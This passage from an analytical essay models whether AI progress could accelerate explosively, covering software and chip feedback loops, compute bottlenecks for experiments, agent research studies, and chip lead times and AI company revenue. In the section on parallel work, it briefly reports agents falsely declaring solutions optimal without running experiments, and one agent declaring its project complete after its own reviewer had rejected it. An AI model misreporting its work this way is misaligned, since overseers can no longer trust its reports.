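If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1.0, the borderline for explosive growth. If AI also does 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors, production adds 0.05, chip research 0.25 and other research about 0.03. The total is then about 1.33, well into the explosive range. Three-quarters of the increase comes from chip research.

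The loops can also reach the borderline together. AI that did half of software research and a tenth of chip research would get there, although either contribution alone would get only halfway. This makes the debate over whether r_S is above or below 1 less decisive, because a software loop that falls slightly short at fixed compute can reach the borderline with a small contribution from the other loops.

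"Software alone" means something different in this model than in AI 2027. AI 2027 holds the developer's compute fixed. In Davidson and colleagues' software-only case, AI works only on software research, but people still design better chips and the economy still buys more of them every year.

Growth in the stock of chips makes a large difference even at the borderline, where r is exactly 1. The growth rate in the software equation then reduces to C^λ, so it depends only on that stock. If the stock is fixed, software that improves threefold a year keeps improving at that rate. But the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued and λ were 0.6, the growth rate would double each year. Software improving threefold a year would be improving ninefold a year one year later, and 81-fold a year the year after that.

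This growth would never reach infinity at a finite date, so it does not count as explosive in the model, though it might look much the same as an explosion to anyone living through it. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that software research could take off on a fixed stock of chips.

### From a threshold to a date

Growth rises long before the sum reaches 1. If one doubling leads to half a doubling, that half leads to a quarter, and so on, totaling two doublings. If one doubling leads to 0.9 of a doubling, the total is ten. Because of this compounding, the first few percentage points of automation raise growth much less than the last few before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI did 8% of tasks in every sector, long-run economic growth would double, and that another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

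These figures are strikingly low. GATE assumes that AI could already do about 10% of tasks in 2025, yet world economic growth has not doubled. This doesn't refute the figures, because firms may not have handed over the tasks that AI can do, and the model's 8% refers to growth after the whole economy has adjusted. But it suggests that a threshold of 13% is a poor guide to when growth would visibly take off, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the share of tasks AI can do today that an explosion is close.

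If the sum is above 1, the quantities in the equations eventually reach infinity, but this could take many decades if the sum is only slightly above 1. Davidson and colleagues simulate several cases to see how long it takes.

| Tasks that AI does | Sum | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Within 6 years |

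The software case is the fastest, even though its sum is lower than the 20% case's. This is probably because software already improves about threefold a year, while general productivity improves far more slowly. A weaker loop can overtake a stronger one if it starts from faster growth. The sum therefore shows whether growth accelerates, but not which scenario is fastest.

The six-year figure also depends on unrealistically high rates of investment. The investment rate strongly affects the date, because a slower build-up of compute delays every later round of the loop. It does not appear in the condition, because doubling the share of output spent on chips doubles purchases once and then has no further effect on growth. Davidson and colleagues give a slower version in an appendix and describe the six-year case as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

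The threshold is therefore a more robust result than the date, which also depends on assumptions about how fast the world invests. The six years start from a point at which AI already does all software research, and the model does not forecast when that will happen.

### Experiments and bottlenecks

The model leaves out compute for experiments. In the model, research effort comes only from human and AI researchers, so better software, which allows more AI researchers to run, helps exactly as much as more chips. If experiments were included, more chips could help more than better software, because they allow both more researchers and more experiments, while more efficient software may only allow more researchers.

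A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that research effort depends half on the number of researchers and half on experiment compute, that AI does all software research, and that r_S is 1. Doubling the number of chips then doubles research effort, which doubles software efficiency. That software doubling adds only half a doubling of research effort, which adds half a doubling of software, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two software doublings. With the original doubling of chips, effective compute doubles three times.

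If AI also does 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, each doubling of effective compute leads to 0.327 of a doubling of chips. Three doublings of effective compute therefore lead to 0.98 of a doubling of chips, just short of the one doubling that started the process. A case that was well above the threshold for explosive growth is now slightly below it. The equal weights are invented, but they show that the result for 5% automation is sensitive to the need for experiments. They also show that money and hardware become more important, since the software loop can no longer sustain itself.

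The model's other simplification is that a large amount of AI work on some tasks can make up for a lack of human work on tasks that only people can do. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in a research project and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold. In the model, research effort rises fourfold (1,000^0.2). But if the project needs every task in fixed proportions, the AI can at best finish its fifth of the work instantly, freeing people to work on the other four-fifths. Research effort then rises by at most 25%, however many AI workers there are.

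Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. As AI workers multiply, each further increase adds less, and growth trails off. The f for each sector in the condition shrinks over time, even though AI still does the same tasks. A sum that begins at 1.33 could fall below 1 within a few rounds.

They answer that AI may also take over new tasks. If it does so fast enough, the gain from each new task makes up for the shrinking gains from the old ones, and growth can still be explosive. The argument is sound, but it assumes the speed of automation. In GATE and in Davidson's earlier takeoff model, larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks, so they have a rule for how quickly automation advances. The growth model has no such rule, so it shows that fast automation could overcome bottlenecks, but not whether investment in AI would make automation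 fast enough.

Sceptics of explosive growth and those who expect it can therefore accept the same condition. They disagree about how far abundant AI work can replace scarce human work and how soon the last human tasks will be automated. The chip industry's history of rising research effort doesn't settle either question, because people did nearly all of the thinking throughout.

### How likely the loops are to accelerate

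In a 2025 note for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine the loops using the same rule, adding up the returns. They give higher odds when the loops run together than for any loop alone.

| Loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | 50% |
| Chip technology only | 65% |
| Chip production only | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
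| All three | 90% |

If the loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops was strong enough alone, and some further chance that two loops too weak alone would be strong enough together. Davidson and colleagues put the combined odds at only 75% because they think the loops would tend to fail together. Both hardware loops are weaker if extra compute does not make AI more intelligent, and all three loops are weaker if extra intelligence does little for research because experiments or other obstacles limit its speed.

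All these odds are guesses from a self-described rough research note, and they again leave aside human obstacles. Still, the increase from 50% for software alone to 90% for all three loops means that hardware would keep growth accelerating in about four-fifths of the cases where software alone would not.

The note's figures can also be used to test the growth model. The note cites 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r_S after accounting for limits on experiments, and it puts the return to chip research at about 3 before the later, more speculative adjustments.

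If r_S is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, AI that does all software research brings the sum to only 0.5. AI then has to do about 8% of the tasks in the other sectors to reach the threshold, or about 11% if r_H is also only 3. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the two changes together raise the required share from 13% to 20%. The combined loops are therefore fairly robust to a weak software loop, provided AI can work in chip design and the wider economy.

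### The same sum for one company

Cunningham and colleagues' paper on recursive self-improvement has a similar condition. It includes data and experiment compute, which Davidson and colleagues' growth model leaves out, but not AI-designed chips. In the paper's model, better software, more training compute or more data makes AI more capable, and more capable AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data.

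Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by how many per cent one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, with everything else unchanged. In simplified notation, progress sustains its own acceleration when

p·s/β + y·(t + d) + y·s·(x + k)/β > 1

The letters stand for the following:

- s, t and d are the gains in AI capability from 1% better software, more training compute and more data.
- y is the gain in output from 1% more capability.
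- p, x and k are the gains in the speed of software research from 1% more capability, more experiment compute and more compute for running AI researchers.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as in the software equation.

The first term is the software loop. The second is an economic loop that needs no progress in algorithms. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for a larger training run or more data, and that makes AI more capable again. In the third term, the money instead pays for software research, with more experiments and more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. If AI has no effect on output, y is zero and only the software loop is left.

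The condition assumes that the stocks of compute and data eventually grow in proportion to output. It also assumes that neither the direct effect of old ideas on new ones nor the second term is strong enough to cause acceleration alone. If either were, there would be no need to add anything up.

Output can mean GDP or a single company's revenue, and y is very different in the two cases. For a single company, published figures allow a rough guess at the second term. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from data on past models that tenfold more training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 15 points. In the AI Futures Project's revenue curve, from August 2026, the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points. If both relationships held and the company increased its training compute in line with its revenue, a tenfold increase in compute would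 bring in enough money for another tenfold increase. The second term would then be about 1, even without better algorithms or more data.

This calculation probably overstates the loop's strength. Customers were also learning to use AI while revenue rose, so a better model alone would not necessarily earn ten times as much. A leading company can also take customers from its rivals, which does not increase the industry's total revenue. A weaker loop could still matter, though, because the software loop adds to it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the software loop now has about 60% of the strength it would need on its own.

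For the whole economy, the second term is currently about 0.003, hundreds of times smaller than for the leading company. This estimate is based on a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. It assumes that AI gains 16 points on the index in that time, the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

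The company-level loop can't stay this strong indefinitely. If revenue grew fourfold a year from the $45 billion that Dean projected for the leading company in 2026, it would exceed the world's economic output in under six years. Well before that, the company's growth would depend on the growth of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the best arguments against a lasting acceleration is that productivity may not rise fast enough to keep funding larger investments in AI research.

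They have not yet estimated the full condition, which needs five quantities that the software loop alone does not. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call even the existing calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of the calibration partly for simplicity and partly because they expect larger loops to be slower. They give no argument for this expectation, but it is plausible because the economic loop has to wait for customers, investors and chip factories.

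In the largest loop, robots build the factories and power supplies for more robots. 80,000 Hours argues that the minimum time needed to build a complete production chain limits how fast this loop can run. Nobody knows how short that time could become. Fruit flies copy themselves, brain included, in about a week, so the physical limit may be far below the years it takes to build a chip factory today.

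Neither condition includes such delays, because both compare only what goes into a loop with what eventually comes out. A loop that takes a month can have the same strength as one that takes five years. A strong economic loop with a lead time of several years could therefore make a slow takeoff much faster but contribute almost nothing to a takeoff that lasts one year. Delays also affect whether a singularity is possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks towards zero.

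## Whether software research stalls without more chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones but buys no hardware. Each AI researcher then has a thousandth of the experiment compute that each human had. If most of them spend their time waiting for compute, a software loop on fixed chips could slow down long before it reaches superintelligence. Experiments already use most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

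### How far thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research labour, human or AI, and experiment compute. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If a cost-minimising company responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2. If σ is 0, it keeps the same ratio whatever the prices, and extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing.

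In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

research effort = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table gives an invented example in which compute and labour have equal weights, and compute stays fixed while labour grows. Each figure is the factor by which research effort rises.

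| σ | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

When σ is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. That limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so it is much higher at 0.9 than at 0.5. In this example, σ must be at least 0.89 to allow the 250-fold speed-up that AI 2027 expects from a superintelligent AI researcher.

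If there is a ceiling, software can keep accelerating on fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. If σ is 1, r has to be large enough to make up for the share of research that depends on compute. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2. The usual condition, an r above 1, applies only when σ is above 1.

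These conditions describe the long run. Under a ceiling of 16, research could still become more than ten times as fast before it stalled, and a takeoff that needed only a few doublings of software might finish before the stall.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they compare the change in relative prices with the change in compute per employee. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that when researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute for each of them. Labour and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop the software loop.

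However, larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version that counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than compute prices fell. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

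The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how research compute changed over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A different constant fraction would not change their estimates, but if the fraction varied, both could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

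Even the result in favour of substitution depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices. With another method, their estimated elasticity of substitution falls from 2.58 to 0.89. That is within the margin of error of 1, but if it were correct, there would be a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300-fold, which would still allow a very large burst of progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

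Fixed compute could also slow software research if the value of better algorithms shows only in ever larger training runs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes they tested this way reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

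Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain, and 88% of it, measured in doublings, came from two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance, and they extrapolate that it reached 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which contributed a further 3.7-fold gain.

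In small training runs, by contrast, they put the total gain at under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for runs that grew with the industry. If a company's chips stopped growing in number, its software progress might therefore slow towards the lower rate. Estimates of r based on past progress would also be too high for that company, because part of that progress came from scale rather than from researchers' work.

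Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. They also did not test better data or reinforcement learning, which have since become important. Cunningham and colleagues accept that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, but suggest that this may be because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would use it. A developer with fixed compute, or an AI assigned to improve itself on fixed compute, would have reason to look for algorithms that improve small runs, as academic researchers already do. The historical record cannot show how well this would work, because leading companies have never had to try it.

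### Getting more out of each experiment

In a 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson replied that AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments better, and use efficiency gains to run more experiments on the same chips.

If researchers can predict the result of a full-scale run from one a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-time gain, and the software loop benefits only if AI keeps getting better at these predictions.

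Small runs can also give misleading results. Before Chinchilla, the best-known scaling rule recommended too little training data, partly because it was based on models that were too small. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, by training several sizes and following the trend. They already knew which algorithm to test, but their success supports Davidson's argument.

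The argument from efficiency is weaker. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at today's level of capability. But the same software makes the company's best model more capable. If useful experiments need models as capable as the best one, the company can't run any more of them than before. In that case, efficiency gains allow more experiments only in research that can use less capable models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that those gains are smaller in small runs.

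*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly compares how well AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments. Both groups worked on the same eight problems in AI research, including how to select training data, with 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip for each attempt. The AI or human designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone.

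The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For leading models, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so if the trend carried over to real AI research, choosing better experiments would more than make up for the missing chips.

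The models' final scores after the full 40 hours have improved more slowly. They double every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, while AI is quickly getting better at reaching a given result with little compute. The two rates are not directly comparable, since a doubled score is not worth the same as doubled compute, but the slower one may be better evidence of whether research would stall.

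Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submitted solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may just be too little for an invention. The problems were also easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested lost about half their compute efficiency or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

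Two other tests by Jaffe and Sherburn examine how far reasoning can replace experiments. In one, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and would close 90% of it by late 2030 if the trend continues. In the other, they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient and cost 53% more to run, but the margin of error includes no improvement.

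### Limits on working in parallel

Some delays would remain even with more chips. Trammell argues that some steps must happen in order, so a company that doubled its stock of chips could run more experiments at the same time but could not finish any one of them sooner. To do that, it would need better technology, such as faster chips.

A million AI researchers also have to come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI copies can start with everything the others know and share code and records immediately, so replacing human teams with AI could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

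Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. The closest results so far come from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), which studies long automated searches for better solutions. A quarter of the way through the budget, larger groups of parallel agents were well behind the smallest group, but they had almost caught up by the end.

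The same study found that agents in an existing system kept declaring their solutions optimal. In 98% of the system's last 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools, so they ran no experiments but still used compute to think. A redesigned system, which kept the research records outside the agents and gave each agent a fresh summary, did better on every task.

Agents can also stop long before they run out of compute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own AI reviewer had rejected the work again. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. In these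 cases, the agents were limited by a lack of persistence or good ideas before they were limited by compute. Better agents would remove that limit, and a shortage of chips might then become the main one.

The most direct way to estimate σ would be to vary experiment compute while holding the researchers fixed, but none of these studies does this. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, would make it easier. It counts an agent's data, training and evaluation against a single budget, which experimenters can raise or lower.

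### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing to know σ by asking how much a better model must speed up research for progress to accelerate on its own. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on past trends, gaining a point takes roughly 15% more effective compute.

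If the stock of chips is fixed, the whole 15% has to come from better software. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, 15% better software takes about 15% more research, so each new point of capability has to make research at least 15% more productive. If it adds less, progress slows unless the company adds chips or people.

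They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not yet shown a clear benefit from AI. Claude models had gained 16 points since then, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

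The true average is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. The 9% estimate also comes from a period when Anthropic's compute was growing. If the number of chips were fixed, engineers would wait longer for experiments, and each point might add less.

But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had made engineers only 1.3 times as productive, each of the last eight would have had to add 15% to reach the fourfold total. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

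The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software improving tenfold a year. If that were right and research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply an upper limit of 1.5-fold a year for small runs. If software improved at only that rate, the threshold would exceed 40%.

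The index is also too imprecise to measure a one-point difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The gain from one model to the next is so hard to distinguish from noise that many data points have to be averaged, and that average responds slowly to change.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds that the rate of software progress matters most. In its model, a software explosion on fixed compute requires AI to take over new research tasks and get more work out of each chip, and to do both fast enough. The explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so 49% is probably too high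 for a company that cannot buy chips.

Anthropic's acceleration in late 2026 suggests that the loop has become stronger, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates it at about twofold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and a lower estimate of 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

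*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early stall, but Anthropic has kept adding compute, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips were fixed. Progress can also speed up while the gain per point is below the threshold, as long as the company keeps adding chips and staff.

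Jaffe and Sherburn extend Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to include better choice of experiments. On TasteVal, each point of capability has recently made experiment compute go about 15% further, almost exactly the gain needed to reach the threshold. If AI ran all the research and the benchmark's trend applied to real AI companies, the software loop would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

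When Jaffe and Sherburn put the same trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%. They call both results naive extrapolations, because findings from a problem that fits on one chip may not apply well to research that uses many thousands of chips.

The result for Cunningham and colleagues' model also depends on AI doing all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments made up more than about 30% of spending. This split is closer to how AI companies have operated. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models and that most research compute went to experiments.

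## How fast AI revenue and investment become working chips

If software research needs more chips to keep accelerating, the length of takeoff depends partly on how soon an AI company can get them. Renting chips that are already running can take days, but getting new ones takes years if manufacturers first have to build a factory.

### From a sale to a running chip

Suppose a bank pays Anthropic for AI agents that write its software. Anthropic adds the money to what it has raised from investors and rents compute from companies such as Amazon and Google. These companies build data centres and fill them with chips, which they design themselves or buy from firms such as Nvidia. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and it may need new machines or a new factory to meet a large order. The data centres also need electricity, so someone may have to build a power plant.

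Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has as much computing power as 700,000 H100s. At that price, $1 billion buys the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, including the building.

How long a company waits for new compute depends on how much it wants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale. The amounts in the table are what one AI company invests in compute when each step becomes the main constraint, not the price of a data centre or factory.

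| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
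| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a factory takes two years, most of it spent waiting for machines, which ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. The chipmaker then has to install them and learn to produce chips with few defects. A new factory in the United States takes two and a half to three years to build, and getting permits can add more time.

Some of these steps can overlap. A cloud company can order chips while the data centre is still being built, and it can open a large site one building at a time. Projects of similar size can also take very different amounts of time. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at its site in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

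Installation, the last step, has become much quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware working for customers in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Because the stock of chips is growing so fast, even a short delay leaves many sold chips unused. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if the delay between sale and use was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

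Epoch AI's lead times do not cover memory, which has also been scarce. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies found the three remaining suppliers of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, had gained unprecedented power to raise prices. So in the short run, some of the extra money spent on AI chips goes to higher memory prices instead of more chips. Memory is made in specialised factories, so adding capacity probably takes years.

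Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. The five largest builders expect to spend about eight times that amount in 2026 alone.

### Taking a larger share of existing chips

A single AI company can avoid most of these delays by outbidding other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models and which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal transferred compute from xAI to Anthropic without increasing the world's total.

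OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a 20% share and increase it by a third each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

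Competition for existing chips also raises their price. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused the increase. If a company's budget doubles while rents rise by 30%, it gets only about 1.5 times as much compute. GATE's adjustment costs represent such price rises, but not the wait for new factories.

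During a takeoff of about a year, new revenue would increase an AI company's compute mainly by letting it rent existing chips. New chips would also arrive, but mostly from orders that cloud companies had placed before takeoff began. It is therefore reasonable to model new chip production over one year with a schedule set outside the model, provided the model also lets the leading company take chips from others.

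### Chip growth, revenue and spending in 2025 and 2026

The world's total AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to data that Epoch AI collected up to January 2026. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold over the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026.

The slowdown follows from slower growth in sales. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 surge kept the total stock growing faster than sales for a while, but if sales keep rising 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at about the same rate. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

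Supply can still jump when a better chip goes into production. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power of its shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Measuring only raw computing power can also understate progress, because running AI agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

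AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the stock of chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The two companies' figures are not fully comparable because, when a customer buys AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

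The two companies' combined revenue growth may have slowed during 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again, which is still faster than in 2025. You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

| Measure | Latest figure | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
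| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $40 billion in August 2026 | From $13 billion in August 2025 |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | About $65 billion in July 2026 | From $9 billion at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $50 billion planned for 2026 | About 3-fold a year |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About 4-fold a year |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | About $700 billion in 2026 | About 70% a year |

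These figures are close to Dean's projection for AI 2027, or somewhat ahead of it. Dean expected the leading company to spend $40 billion on compute and earn $45 billion in revenue in 2026. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion, and Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $45 billion, though its revenue for the whole year may differ.

The five companies in the last row, often called hyperscalers, hold most of the world's AI compute. FactSet (2026) expects them to spend over $690 billion in their 2026 financial years on capital, meaning buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' average forecast for the year's AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Only part of the money buys chips that will run soon. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of it pays for future capacity, such as data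 centre leases and power contracts, and for maintaining existing systems.

### Revenue and investors' expectations

OpenAI's revenue does not cover its planned spending on compute. According to Epoch AI, the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its annualised revenue was over $40 billion in August. A full year at about that rate would pay for around four-fifths of the compute and leave nothing for staff or other costs. OpenAI has to cover the rest with money it has raised or borrowed.

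Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025. That December, it projected a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, compute cost it nearly $10 billion, while its sales would bring in about $16 billion at the annualised rate it had reached in July. Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs, and it counts money that cloud companies keep as revenue. Still, it could probably pay for most or all of its current compute from sales, which it couldn't do a year earlier.

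The hyperscalers have paid for the build-out mainly with money from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, a quarter of the five hyperscalers' capital spending. This comparison makes AI look less profitable than it is, because data centres last for years and some are used to improve advertising rather than to sell AI directly. Even so, AI revenue at its 2026 level could not have paid for the 2026 build-out.

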